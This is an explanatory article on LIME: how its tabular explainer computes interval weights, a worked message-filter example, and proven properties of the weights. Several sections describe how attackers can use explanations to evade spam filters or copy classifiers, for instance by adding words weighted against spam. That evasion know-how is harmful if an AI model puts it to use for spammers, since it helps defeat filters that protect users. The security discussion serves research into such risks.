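# LIME: how it explains a classifier's decisions, and how attackers use its explanations

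## Classifiers, explanations and the people who read them

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains individual decisions of a machine-learning classifier. It takes one input, such as an e-mail or a loan application, and returns a short list of that input's features. Each feature has a numerical weight, whose sign shows whether the feature counted for or against the classifier's answer and whose size shows how much. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented the method as a way for people to judge whether to trust a model. Security researchers have since also taken an interest in LIME, because someone trying to evade or copy a classifier can read the same list.

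### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Its developers usually collect examples whose class they already know, rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. A training algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the known classes.

Spam filters are a familiar kind of classifier. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes one that gives every e-mail a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the e-mail is spam. Whoever runs the filter chooses a threshold, and only e-mails that score above it go to the spam folder. At a threshold of 0.5, e-mails that score 0.51 and 0.99 both go there; at 0.95, only the second does. A higher threshold keeps more legitimate mail out of the spam folder but lets more spam into the inbox, so the choice depends on which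 mistake is worse. The threshold also determines how far a spammer has to lower a message's score. At 0.95, a message that scores 0.99 gets through if rewording brings it down to 0.94, although the filter still estimates a 94% probability that it is spam.

The filter works from numbers, so each e-mail must first be converted into numbers. *Spambase*, a public dataset from 1999 in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, represents each of its 4,601 e-mails as a row of 57 values. Forty-eight values give the frequency of particular words or digit strings ("free", "money", "credit"), six give the frequency of characters such as the dollar sign, and three measure runs of capital letters. This kind of list is called a feature vector. Every e-mail has the same 57 entries in the same order, and the classifier receives no other information about it.

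Each row is a point in a 57-dimensional space, which works much like a map with more axes. The decision boundary is the surface that separates the points classified as spam from the rest. AltexSoft's glossary entry *Decision boundary* notes that logistic regression (the kind of model in Google's example) draws a flat boundary, while neural networks and decision trees can produce curved and irregular ones. A given feature pushes in the same direction for every e-mail when the boundary is flat, but when it is irregular, an extra dollar sign may matter a great deal for one message and not at all for another. A single ranking of features for the whole filter can then mislead. LIME describes only how the classifier behaves around one input.

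### Why people call a model a black box

*How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, describes three reasons a classifier can be opaque. The owner may keep its workings secret, or the reader may lack the technical training to follow them. The third reason is machine learning itself, where the nature of the algorithms and the scale at which they run can leave the developer understanding little more than the customer. Ribeiro and his co-authors worked with a random forest, a model that pools the answers of many decision trees, in this case 1,000. Its owner can print every tree and still have no usable explanation of why the model classified one product review as negative.

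"Black box" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Developers use it for a model that nobody can make sense of, even with full access, while security researchers use it for a model that an outsider can only query. LIME treats every model as a black box in the second sense, querying it without examining its internals, even when the person running LIME owns the model.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its many variants, describes LIME as *post hoc*, *local* and *model-agnostic*. LIME is post hoc because it explains a finished model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that is readable from the start, such as a small decision tree, which may predict less accurately. LIME is local because each explanation covers one prediction. It is model-agnostic because it uses only inputs and outputs, so the same procedure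 works on a random forest, a neural network or a commercial service that returns scores. This makes LIME convenient for a data scientist comparing several models, but it also lets any outsider who can submit inputs and read scores run LIME on the model.

The best-known method related to LIME is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a model's score among the input's features using Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Like LIME, SHAP can explain a single prediction of any model using only its inputs and outputs.

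### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues, then at the University of Washington, started from the concern that people will not use a model they do not trust, sometimes with good reason. They divided this concern into two questions, the first of which is whether to act on a particular prediction. In their example, a doctor's software predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can use medical knowledge to accept or reject the reasoning.

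The other question is whether to deploy a model at all. Developers usually decide by measuring its accuracy on examples held back from training. That test fails when the held-back examples share a flaw with the training data. The paper cites a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that relies on the ID will score well in testing and be useless in a new hospital. Developers couldn't see this problem in a table of predictions, but a list of influential features would include "patient ID".

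They also gave an example of their own, a classifier that separates newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern that came from how the posts were collected.

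One explanation is not enough to establish that a whole model is trustworthy, so the paper adds a procedure, SP-LIME, that picks a few inputs whose explanations together cover the features that matter most across the dataset. Readers who don't have the patience to go through many explanations can review this small set.

An explanation must be short enough for its reader, which rules out a linear model with thousands of weights. It must also have local fidelity, meaning that it matches how the classifier behaves near the input being explained. These demands conflict, because a complete description of the model would be perfectly faithful but unreadable. LIME compromises by submitting many altered copies of the input to the classifier and fitting a small linear model, called the surrogate model, to the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that where the classifier is highly non-linear even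 close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind.

The doctors, practitioners and crowd workers who read explanations in the 2016 paper all have an interest in the classifier being right, and none of them is an attacker.

The method spread quickly among researchers. Knab and colleagues report that 21,343 papers on the preprint server arXiv had cited the original by 21 January 2025, though citations are weak evidence of how many working systems run LIME. Research on the method continues. *TransLIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed article, extends it for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns.

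### Rows of features and pictures

Much of the published work on explanations and on attacks uses images. Applying its results to feature vectors requires some care.

A single pixel means little to a reader, so for a picture LIME groups neighbouring pixels into patches, greys out different combinations of patches and reports which ones mattered. The explanation is a highlighted region, and the reader has to work out which property of the region mattered. Some behaviour cannot be explained this way. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain. The entries of a feature vector already have names and often units, so LIME can report on them directly. It gives weighted statements such as "feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8", which are much closer to something a person can act on than a highlighted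 region is.

Attackers also face different constraints with feature vectors than with images. NIST, the US standards institute, points out in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning (2025) that image data is continuous, so an attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small for a human to notice. A feature vector usually doesn't have to look unchanged to a person, but its entries have to be consistent with each other. In Spambase, for example, one entry is the length of the longest run of capitals and another is the total length of all such runs. An attacker who raises the first without the second soon has a row that corresponds to no possible e-mail. NIST cites work on network traffic and phishing detection in which methods built for continuous data produced infeasible inputs of this sort. A spammer also has to make every change to the row by changing the wording of a message.

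### Who reads an explanation

*A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, surveys security problems around explanation methods. It lists explanations as a potential benefit to professionals who use a model (such as physicians), the people its decisions affect, and the developers who build it. It also mentions regulatory audits.

These readers want different things from the same list of weights. A developer is looking for faults to fix, such as "patient ID" appearing near the top. An auditor wants to know whether the system relies on anything it should not, and so cares a great deal whether the explanation is true of the model or merely plausible. Someone who has lost an account or been refused a loan wants to know the reason and what would change the outcome. Pachl and colleagues count the European Union's data-protection regulation and its AI Act among the pressures on organisations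 to provide such reasons.

An attacker wants to know which features to alter, or enough about how the model works to copy it. He may have an ordinary customer account and ask for explanations of his own inputs, which makes him hard to tell apart from an applicant who wants to know what to change. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy models or expose private data. They argue that anyone assessing the risk should say who asked for the explanation, whose data it concerns and who the adversary is. Sometimes one person fills all three roles. In other cases the attacker obtains a report that the service wrote for someone else, or computes an explanation himself from the model's ordinary answers.

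The model's owner can also be the dishonest party. Pachl and colleagues distinguish attacks that use explanations from attacks on the explanations themselves. In the second kind, which is the most serious threat to an auditor, someone tampers with the model, the input or the explanation method so that the explanation misleads the reader.

### What an attacker can see and do

NIST sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. An attacker with black-box access can submit inputs and read the outputs, but knows little or nothing else. Many levels of knowledge fall between these two. For example, a spammer might know which 57 quantities a filter measures but not how it combines them.

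Some black-box services return a score, and others return only the final label. A score is more useful to an attacker because it changes even when an edit to the input helps only a little, while the label stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary. A service that returns explanations reveals even more. Oksuz and colleagues complain that researchers call all of these services "black-box", even one that returns the exact slope of the score with respect to every feature. They say this makes claims about risk and defences hard to compare.

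In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a deployed classifier misclassifies it. The idea is older than the current interest in neural networks, and NIST traces it to work that includes two 2004 papers on linear spam filters. In model extraction, the attacker submits many inputs to the target model, records the outputs and trains a copy to reproduce them.

An attacker who has extracted a copy of a model can use it to prepare an evasion attack on the original. He has white-box access to the copy, so he can work out which alterations fool it and then submit the altered input to the real target. Researchers call this transfer, and it succeeds often enough to matter. One explanation NIST reports is that models built for the same task tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries.

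A LIME explanation that helps a developer fix a classifier can also help an attacker evade it. In Spambase, the legitimate messages came from the work and personal mail of the people who assembled the dataset, so the word "george" and the area code 650 became signs that a message was not spam. A developer who sees "george" weighted against spam in an explanation can recognise an accident of the data and remove the word, while a spammer who sees the same explanation can add the word to messages. Oksuz and colleagues write that explanations are useful because they reveal structure that a label or score does not, and that this structure can become a target for attack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports testing nine transfer attacks across 181 models. Attackers did better when the model they practised on matched the target in whether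 it had a defence. The paper's analysis concludes that knowing whether the target has a defence can sometimes be enough to damage its security. The experiment concerned defences, not feature weights, so it supports the concern about LIME only by analogy.

Attackers can do a good deal without an explanation. NIST reports that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. When Ribeiro and colleagues timed LIME on a random forest, a single explanation took 5,000 altered copies of the input, each of them a query. An attacker who has to compute the explanation may therefore use more queries than a direct attack would need, while one who receives it from the service needs no extra queries. To measure what the explanation adds, Oksuz and colleagues propose comparing the same attacker, with the same knowledge and number of queries, with and without it. Many of the studies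 they reviewed also changed something else, such as the query strategy or the design of the copy model, so they do not isolate the explanation's contribution.

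## How LIME computes weights and intervals for a list of features

The weights in a LIME explanation are the coefficients of the surrogate model, which LIME fits to the classifier's scores for artificial inputs called perturbed samples. Ribeiro and colleagues developed the method on text and images, and the public software library added a version for tables. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the table version step by step in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. Published descriptions disagree about a few of its default settings, so these are worth checking against the source file, *lime tabular*. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, hosts a copy.

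### The objective

Let f(x) be the score that the classifier gives to an input x, and let g be a candidate surrogate model. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of x as the g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The first term, L, measures local unfaithfulness, meaning how badly g reproduces the classifier's scores near x. The second, Ω, measures complexity. For a linear model it can simply be the number of features with a non-zero weight. The function π determines what "near" means, by giving each perturbed sample an influence that shrinks with its distance from x. With a linear surrogate model, L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

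L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the perturbed samples, and each sample appears in the formula in two forms. The classifier takes the complete feature vector, z, and the surrogate model takes z′, a list of 0s and 1s that a person can read more easily. For a text, a 1 means that a word of the original is still there, and a 0 means that LIME has removed it.

Ribeiro and colleagues limit each explanation to K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too much computation, so they choose them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. They then calculate the weights of the chosen features with ordinary least squares.

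The formula doesn't specify how to generate the samples, what 0 and 1 stand for when a feature is a number, or how fast a sample's influence should fall with distance. The meaning of a statement like "feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8" depends on how the library implements these details.

### Cutting each feature into intervals

To explain a table row, the library needs a reference table, normally the classifier's training data. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that it can be a different dataset. The user can also supply summary statistics instead of the rows. An outsider who runs LIME on somebody else's model will usually have to find a substitute table, so their intervals may differ from the owner's even though the classifier is the same.

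By default, the library splits every numeric feature into four intervals at its quartiles, the three values that divide the reference data into four equally large groups. A value that falls exactly on an edge belongs to the lower interval, so the printed statements take the form "links ≤ 1.00", "1.00 < links ≤ 3.00" and "links > 8.00". The library rounds the printed edges to two decimal places but uses the exact values in its calculations. A feature measured in thousandths can therefore have an edge that prints as 0.00.

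Many real features have fewer than four intervals. If more than three quarters of the e-mails in a table lack a word, all three quartiles of that word's frequency are zero. The library merges identical edges, which leaves two intervals, "≤ 0.00" and "> 0.00". For a rare word in a dataset like Spambase, the interval in the explanation then shows only whether the word is absent or present.

Users can choose ten intervals instead of four, each still holding about the same number of examples. They can also choose an "entropy" option, which sets the edges with a small decision tree trained on the known classes and produces at most eight intervals. In the iris dataset of flower measurements, the quartiles of petal length are 1.60, 4.35 and 5.10 cm, and the interval from 1.60 to 4.35 cm spans the gap between one species' petal lengths and those of the other two. The entropy option cuts at 2.45,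 4.45, 4.75 and 5.15 cm, and its first edge falls in that gap.

### Drawing the samples and scoring them

For each feature in a perturbed sample, the library picks an interval at random, then draws a number within it from a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve cut off at the interval's edges. The curve takes its mean and standard deviation from the reference values in the interval. The lowest interval starts at the smallest value in the reference table and the highest ends at the largest, so these draws never give the classifier a value outside the table's range.

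Garreau and von Luxburg write that LIME picks each interval with equal probability. The code in *lime tabular* instead picks each interval in proportion to how often it occurs in the reference table. The two rules agree when every interval holds a quarter of the data, but differ when intervals have merged. For a word that 85% of e-mails lack, the code draws "absent" 85% of the time, whereas the equal-probability rule would draw it half the time.

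The official reference pages for the LIME package describe numeric features as draws from a normal distribution, rescaled with the mean and standard deviation of the training data. The code does this only when the user switches the intervals off. By default, it first converts each number to an interval and from then on treats it like a category.

The library draws each feature independently. Garreau and von Luxburg note that even features that are highly correlated in the training data are therefore uncorrelated in the samples. This makes some rows impossible, such as Spambase rows whose capital-run lengths contradict each other. Counts can also be fractions, because the library draws them from a continuous distribution. The classifier still scores these rows, and LIME uses the scores to build the explanation.

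For a table under the default settings, the draws also don't depend on the input that LIME is explaining. LIME builds new rows from the statistics of the reference table, whereas for text it makes altered copies of the input by deleting words. The input is the first of the 5,000 samples, so only 4,999 are drawn at random. LIME also codes each sample by comparing it with the input feature by feature, writing 1 if the two share an interval and 0 if they do not.

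The library then submits all 5,000 complete rows to the classifier. The classifier must return a probability for each class; if it returns a single column of labels, the library stops with an error. Ribeiro and colleagues' definition also allows f to be a yes-or-no indicator. When there are several classes, LIME fits a separate surrogate model for each class the user asks about.

### How much influence a distant sample keeps

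The library measures the distance between a sample and the input on the lists of 0s and 1s. The input's own list consists entirely of 1s, so the squared distance is just the number of features whose intervals differ. Call that number m. The influence of the sample is

π = exp(−m / 2w²)

where w is the kernel width. A larger width lets distant samples count for more. (The 2016 paper's formula has no factor of 2, so a given width in the library corresponds to a width about 1.41 times as large in the paper.)

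LIME's default width for d features is 0.75√d. The code multiplies the square root of the number of columns by 0.75, and the comment beside it gives the same formula. Some descriptions in the literature also use this formula, but Garreau and von Luxburg print √(0.75d). For a table with 57 features, the default is 5.66, whereas their formula gives 6.54.

With the default width, a sample's influence is exp(−8m/9d), which depends only on the fraction of features that differ from the input's. The most distant samples share no interval with the input, so m equals d and their influence is exp(−8/9). They therefore count about 41% as much as the input, however many features there are.

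With many features, the default kernel also gives nearer and farther samples nearly equal influence. Suppose a table has 57 features, each split into four equally full intervals. A typical sample falls in a different interval from the input for about 43 features, which gives it an influence of 0.51, and roughly 95% of samples have an influence between 0.46 and 0.57. LIME's explanation is then local mostly because the coding compares the input's own intervals with all the others.

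Garreau and von Luxburg observe that a sample can be close to the input in ordinary distance and still count as different because an edge lies between them. If one edge is at 3 and the next is at 8, LIME treats 2.9 links as different from 3.1, but treats 3.1 and 7.9 as the same.

Software built on the library can change these settings without the user noticing. DIANNA, a Python package for explaining models, wraps LIME's table explainer, and DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* sets the kernel width to 25 regardless of the number of features. At that width, a sample that differs from the input in all 57 features still has about 96% as much influence as the input itself. Two explanations labelled "LIME" may therefore have used quite different settings, so a reader needs to know the width to compare them.

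### Fitting the surrogate model and showing the result

The library fits the surrogate model with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights that pulls all the weights slightly towards zero. The default penalty constant is 1. Garreau and von Luxburg explained the same input 100 times, using 5,000 samples each time, and found that a penalty of 1 gave practically the same weights as no penalty, while a penalty of 1,000 visibly shrank them. The default penalty has little effect at the default number of samples because the squared errors add up over thousands of samples while the penalty stays the same size.

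An explanation lists at most ten features unless the user asks for a different number. If the user asks for six or fewer, the library adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. For longer lists, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest weights, ignoring their signs. It then refits the surrogate model using only the features it kept and lists them by the size of their weights, again ignoring signs. The lasso procedure from the 2016 paper is still available but is no longer the default.

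The library also records how well the surrogate model fits the samples and what it predicts for the explained input. The standard chart shows the classifier's probabilities beside the bars for each weight but omits both of these figures, so readers can't tell from the chart alone whether the surrogate model's prediction is close to the classifier's.

### A worked example: a message filter

Readers can follow the whole calculation by hand using a small invented filter, which scores a message by its number of links and the age of the sender's account. The score is 0.9 if the message has more than 6 links and the account is at most 30 days old, and 0.1 otherwise. In the reference table, the quartiles are 1, 3 and 8 for links, and 30, 200 and 900 days for account age.

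The message to explain has 7 links and comes from a 10-day-old account, so it scores 0.9. It falls in the intervals "3 < links ≤ 8" and "age ≤ 30". Suppose 40% of the values LIME draws in the links interval are above 6 links.

With two features, the kernel width is 0.75 × √2, or 1.06. A sample that differs from the message in one feature has an influence of exp(−4/9), which is 0.641. One that differs in both has an influence of 0.411. Each interval holds a quarter of the data, so the draws fall into four groups:

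| Group of samples | Share of draws | Influence | Share × influence | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same interval for age and links | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.4200 |
| Same interval for age only | 0.1875 | 0.641 | 0.1202 | 0.3667 |
| Same interval for links only | 0.1875 | 0.641 | 0.1202 | 0.1000 |
| Different intervals for both | 0.5625 | 0.411 | 0.2313 | 0.1000 |

In the top row, 40% of the samples have more than 6 links and score 0.9, and the other 60% score 0.1, so the average is 0.42. In the next row, the number of links falls into one of the three other intervals. Only the interval above 8 produces high scores, so a third of these samples score 0.9 and the average is 0.3667. The accounts in the last two rows are all older than 30 days, so every sample there scores 0.1.

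Because LIME draws the features independently and influence depends only on how many of them differ, each weight has a simple meaning when there are many samples. It is the weighted mean score inside the interval minus the weighted mean score outside it. (Garreau and von Luxburg prove a general formula that covers this case.)

For "age ≤ 30", the mean inside the interval comes from the first two rows:

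(0.0625 × 0.4200 + 0.1202 × 0.3667) / (0.0625 + 0.1202) = 0.3849

The mean outside is 0.1000, so the weight is 0.2849, or about +0.28.

For "3 < links ≤ 8", the mean inside comes from the first and third rows:

(0.0625 × 0.4200 + 0.1202 × 0.1000) / (0.0625 + 0.1202) = 0.2095

The mean outside comes from the second and fourth:

(0.1202 × 0.3667 + 0.2313 × 0.1000) / (0.1202 + 0.2313) = 0.1912

The difference is 0.018, or about +0.02.

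The surrogate model's prediction for the message follows from the same table. The weighted mean score over all samples is 0.1974, and for each feature 34.2% of the weighted samples share the message's interval. A regression line passes through the averages of its data, and the message has a 1 for both features where the average is 0.342. The prediction is therefore

0.1974 + (1 − 0.342) × (0.285 + 0.018) = 0.397

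The surrogate model predicts about 0.40 for a message that the filter scores at 0.9. The ridge penalty and the randomness of an actual run would shift these figures slightly. The other formula for the kernel width, which gives weights of 0.284 and 0.017, would change them only in the third decimal place.

### Reading the example

The explanation of this message would be "age ≤ 30: +0.28; 3 < links ≤ 8: +0.02". The numbers 3 and 8 are quartiles of the reference table and would stay the same even if someone replaced the filter with a completely different one. A reader might well mistake them for the filter's thresholds, but its only threshold for links is 6. The 30 days match a real threshold only because the example sets a quartile there. If the first quartile were 45 days, the explanation would contain "age ≤ 45", but the filter would still switch at 30. LIME's output doesn't show which interval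 edges match the filter's thresholds.

The weights are misleading in a different way. The number of links gets a very small weight, even though deleting one link from this message lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.1. This is because the weight reflects the difference between the average score inside the interval and the average outside it. Only 40% of the samples inside the interval have enough links to trigger the filter, and a third of those outside do too, since they include all the messages with more than 8 links. The two averages are therefore nearly equal.

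The weight can even have the wrong sign. If the proportion of draws above 6 links were one third instead of 40%, the weight would be zero. At 20%, the weight would be about −0.04, and the links would appear in the explanation as evidence that the message was harmless, although it could not have scored 0.9 without them.

The filter gives a score of 0.1 to another message from the same 10-day-old account, this one with 6 links. Its feature values fall into the same two intervals, so LIME's samples, codes and influences are the same as before, and apart from random variation the message gets the same explanation: +0.28 for age, +0.02 for links and a predicted score of 0.40. (The input is one of the 5,000 samples, but a single sample changes the weights very little.) The two messages get the same explanation even though they are on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and the surrogate model's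 prediction is far from the filter's score for both.

The weights correctly measure average effects across samples drawn from this table, with LIME's weighting. For example, an account age of at most 30 days raises the average score by 0.28. But reading that average as the effect of a particular change to a particular message can be misleading. A developer might wrongly conclude that the filter hardly uses links. A spammer might conclude that he needs an older account, which does work, and overlook that deleting one link works just as well. He might also assume that leaving the interval "3 < links ≤ 8" in either direction would help, but a message with 9 links still scores 0.9.

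The gap between 0.40 and 0.9 is a warning sign, and anyone with access to the library's output can check for it. A small gap doesn't rule out a problem, because a surrogate model can match the score at one point and still have weights that describe the surroundings badly. The problem in this example arises because the filter's rule requires two conditions at once, which a sum of separate weights cannot represent. More samples would only make LIME's estimates of +0.28 and +0.02 more stable.

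### Categories, words and signals

Some features, such as country or payment method, are categories rather than quantities. The library draws each value as often as it occurs in the reference table and writes 1 if a sample has the same value as the input. The explanation then contains statements such as "payment=card". The weight compares that value with all the others, mixed in proportion to how common they are. If 90% of payments are by card, only about 500 of the 5,000 samples show what happens with any other method.

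The user has to tell the library which columns are categories, and it treats all others as continuous. Categories must be stored as whole numbers, so a forgotten column is easy to miss. An unlisted column of country codes would produce a statement like "2.00 < country ≤ 5.00", which is meaningless.

For text, the library has a separate explainer. It picks a random number of the message's distinct words, deletes every occurrence of them and submits the remaining text to the classifier. A 0 here means that the word was deleted, whereas in a table it means only that the value came from some other interval. A word's weight is therefore closer to the effect of one specific edit than an interval's weight is, although it still averages over many different deletions of the other words.

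LIME's text explainer can only mention words that the message contains. In Spambase, for example, the word "george" is a sign of legitimate mail. If a spam message doesn't contain "george" and LIME explains it as text, the word cannot appear in the explanation. If LIME explains the same message as a row of 57 values, the row has an entry for "george" even though its value is zero, and the explanation may include "george ≤ 0.00" with a positive weight towards spam. A reader learns from this that adding the word might lower the spam score. The choice between text and table therefore affects what an attacker could learn, even with the same classifier and message.

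Word counts can also come as a sparse matrix, a storage format that keeps only the non-zero entries. For such data, the library switches the intervals off and, like the text explainer, alters only the words that occur in the input. It draws new counts from a normal distribution without cutting off the tails, so the classifier can receive fractional or negative counts.

Signals recorded over time, such as a heartbeat or network traffic, add another difficulty because their values come in a fixed order. The library includes a version for recurrent neural networks, which read sequences one step at a time. It flattens the sequence into a single row in which every measurement at every time step is a separate feature, so three quantities recorded at 100 time steps become 300 features. LIME then draws the value at each step independently, which turns a smooth curve into noise.

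The alternative is to cut the signal into segments, as LIME divides a picture into patches. Each segment is one feature for the surrogate model, coded 1 when LIME leaves it unchanged and 0 when LIME replaces it with something neutral. Garreau and von Luxburg mention a variant of this approach that Mishra and colleagues published for time series in 2017. Segments keep the number of features small and preserve the signal's shape within each piece. However, someone must decide what counts as neutral. It could be silence, the signal's average value or random noise, and a classifier may react differently to each. For example, if a network monitor treats a sudden stop in traffic as suspicious and LIME replaces segments with zeros, LIME will partly measure the monitor's response to the artificial gap.

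### Running LIME without intervals

Users can avoid the problems with intervals by switching them off. The library then draws each numeric feature from a normal distribution with the feature's overall mean and standard deviation. It gives the surrogate model the actual values, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A feature's weight is therefore the change in the score when that feature rises by one standard deviation.

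A slope shows the direction of a feature's effect. In the message filter, a positive slope for links would indicate that more links tend to raise the score, whereas "3 < links ≤ 8" doesn't show whether more or fewer links would raise it. LIME would also distinguish the 6-link message from the 7-link one, although their explanations would still be close because the samples are spread so widely. Intervals can represent a feature that raises the score in the middle of its range and lowers it at both ends, which a single slope cannot do.

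By default, the library centres the samples on the average of the training data, wherever the input is. The "sample around instance" option centres them on the input instead, but the code uses this option only when the intervals are off. Because the intervals are on by default, a user who changes only this option might believe that the explanation has become more local when nothing has changed.

Feature selection also works differently in this mode. When an explanation will list more than six features, the library ranks them by the weight multiplied by the difference between the input's value and the feature's mean. A feature whose value equals the mean therefore scores zero and ranks last, however large its weight. This does not happen with intervals, because the input's code is always 1.

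Other software handles intervals differently. Garreau and von Luxburg mention two packages for the programming language R: localModel, which computes new intervals for every input it explains, and iml, which uses no intervals.

### Classifiers that take several kinds of input

Many filters take more than one kind of input, such as the text of a message and a row of numbers about the sender. Each of LIME's standard explainers handles only one kind, so an analyst has to decide what to do with the others.

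An analyst can run LIME on one kind of input at a time and hold the others fixed. For example, LIME can vary the sender's numbers first and then, in a separate run, delete words from the text. DIME, which Lyu, Liang and colleagues published in 2022, builds on this idea. It separates the part of the score that each kind of input contributes alone from the part that depends on their combination, then runs LIME on each part. LEMON (2026) instead fits one surrogate model to all the kinds of input together.

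The two approaches can give very different weights for the same classifier. For example, a filter might score a message 0.9 if it contains the word "free" and comes from an account at most 30 days old, and 0.1 otherwise. The message being explained meets both conditions, and the first quartile of account age is again 30 days. When the text is held fixed, every sample contains "free", so the score depends only on the account's age and "age ≤ 30" receives a weight of 0.8. When the account is held fixed, "free" also receives 0.8. The weights add up to 1.6, twice the 0.8 by which the score can change, because each run assigns the whole effect of the combination to the feature it varies.

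In a joint fit, LIME varies the word and the age in the same samples. If "free" remains in half of the weighted samples and the account's age stays in its interval in a third of them, the weight for age is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, and the weight for the word is 0.8 × 0.33, or 0.27. A reader can compare the weights directly because they come from the same samples. However, the weights also depend on how often each feature kept its original value, and the word's weight is smaller only because the account's age changed more often.

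The separate runs describe this particular message more accurately, since either removing the word or waiting until the account is older would lower the score by 0.8. They are therefore more useful to someone who wants to know what a single edit would do. Comparing how much the classifier relies on text and on account data requires weights on a common scale, which a joint fit provides.

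## What has been proved about LIME's weights

In the message-filter example, each weight was the average score inside an interval minus the average score outside it. A theorem that Garreau and von Luxburg proved about LIME for tables shows that its weights can be read this way for any classifier. They wanted to know whether LIME makes sense on models people can already understand, such as linear models and small decision trees. If it fails on those, they argued, there is no reason to trust it on a deep neural network.

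### The theorem

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input give slightly different weights. As the number of samples grows, the weights settle on fixed values that depend on the classifier, the input's intervals and LIME's settings. Suppose a table has d features, each cut into p equally likely intervals, and the kernel width is w. The weight of feature j then settles on

β_j = pc / ((pc − 1) c^d) × ( pc × E[π z′_j f(z)] − E[π f(z)] )

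where

c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) × exp(−1 / 2w²)

E is the average over all samples LIME could draw. As before, π is a sample's influence and f(z) is its score. The code z′_j is 1 if the sample's value for feature j falls in the same interval as the input's, and 0 otherwise.

The formula becomes readable after some rearranging. The average influence of a sample is c^d, and the samples that share the input's interval for feature j hold a fraction 1/(pc) of the total influence. Substituting both gives

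β_j = weighted mean score inside the interval − weighted mean score outside it

When the kernel width is very large, every sample counts equally, and the formula reduces to

β_j = p/(p − 1) × ( mean score inside the interval − mean score of all samples )

This is the same difference between inside and outside the interval, but with ordinary averages. LIME's default width is close to this limit when a table has many features. With 57 features, each divided into four intervals, the samples inside an interval have 25.3% of the total influence, compared with 25% at the limit.

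### Assumptions and sample sizes

The theorem requires the classifier's score to be bounded, as a probability always is. It leaves out the ridge penalty, which has little effect at the default settings. The input must also lie within the range of the reference table, so the theorem doesn't cover a message with more links than any message in the table.

Garreau and von Luxburg also left out feature selection and, unlike the library's code, gave every interval the same probability. The result about the difference between inside and outside still holds with feature selection and unequal probabilities, because it requires only that features are drawn independently and that each sample's influence is a product of one factor per feature. Under those conditions, the 0–1 codes of different features are uncorrelated in the weighted samples, so dropping some features from the surrogate model doesn't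 change the values that the other features' weights converge to.

The number of samples is a weaker point. For a classifier that returns probabilities, the theorem guarantees that the weights are within ε of their final values, with probability 1 − η, once the number of samples n satisfies

n ≥ 2^15 × d^7 × p^8 × exp(2/w²) × log(8d/η) / (c^(4d) × ε²)

By this formula, LIME would need about 10^16 samples to keep the error for the two-feature message filter to at most 0.1 with 95% probability, but it uses 5,000. The theorem therefore establishes which values the weights approach as the number of samples grows, while the evidence that 5,000 samples get close to those values is experimental. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on linear models with 10 and 20 features and on decision trees of depth 3, and the weights clustered around the predicted values.

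The guarantee is practically useless at small kernel widths. Garreau and von Luxburg describe the required number of samples as polynomial in the number of features d, but when the width is small and fixed, the factor 1/c^(4d) grows exponentially with d. At a width of 0.5, with ten features in four intervals each, that factor alone exceeds 10^18. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the theorem hard to use for widths below 1 once there are more than about ten features.

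Choosing the samples more carefully may reduce the number needed. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) derives a sufficient number of queries for EAGLE, a LIME variant that picks samples that are close to the input and informative about the weights that are still uncertain. That guarantee doesn't apply to LIME, which draws its samples at random.

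### Adding models together, and ignoring unused features

If a classifier's score is the sum of two other models' scores, each of its LIME weights is the sum of the corresponding weights for those two models. This is because the formula for the weights uses averages of the scores, and averages add in the same way. A random forest's score is the average of its trees' scores, so its LIME weights can be worked out from those of its trees. For example, the weight of "links > 8" for a forest of 1,000 trees is the average of that feature's weights for the individual trees.

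Small changes to a classifier's scores also cause only small changes to LIME's weights. Garreau and von Luxburg prove a limit on the change in the whole list of weights, but the difference formula gives a simpler limit for a single weight. If no score changes by more than 0.01, neither average can change by more than 0.01, so the weight can't change by more than 0.02. An outsider with a close copy of a classifier can therefore compute nearly the same explanations from the copy, if it also closely matches the original on LIME's artificial rows.

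A feature that the classifier doesn't use gets a weight of zero, apart from random noise. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this for every bounded classifier, and checked it with a model of wine quality that ignored six of its features. It holds because LIME draws features independently. Splitting the samples by whether an unused feature falls inside its interval doesn't change the distribution of the other features, so the classifier's average score is the same inside the interval as outside.

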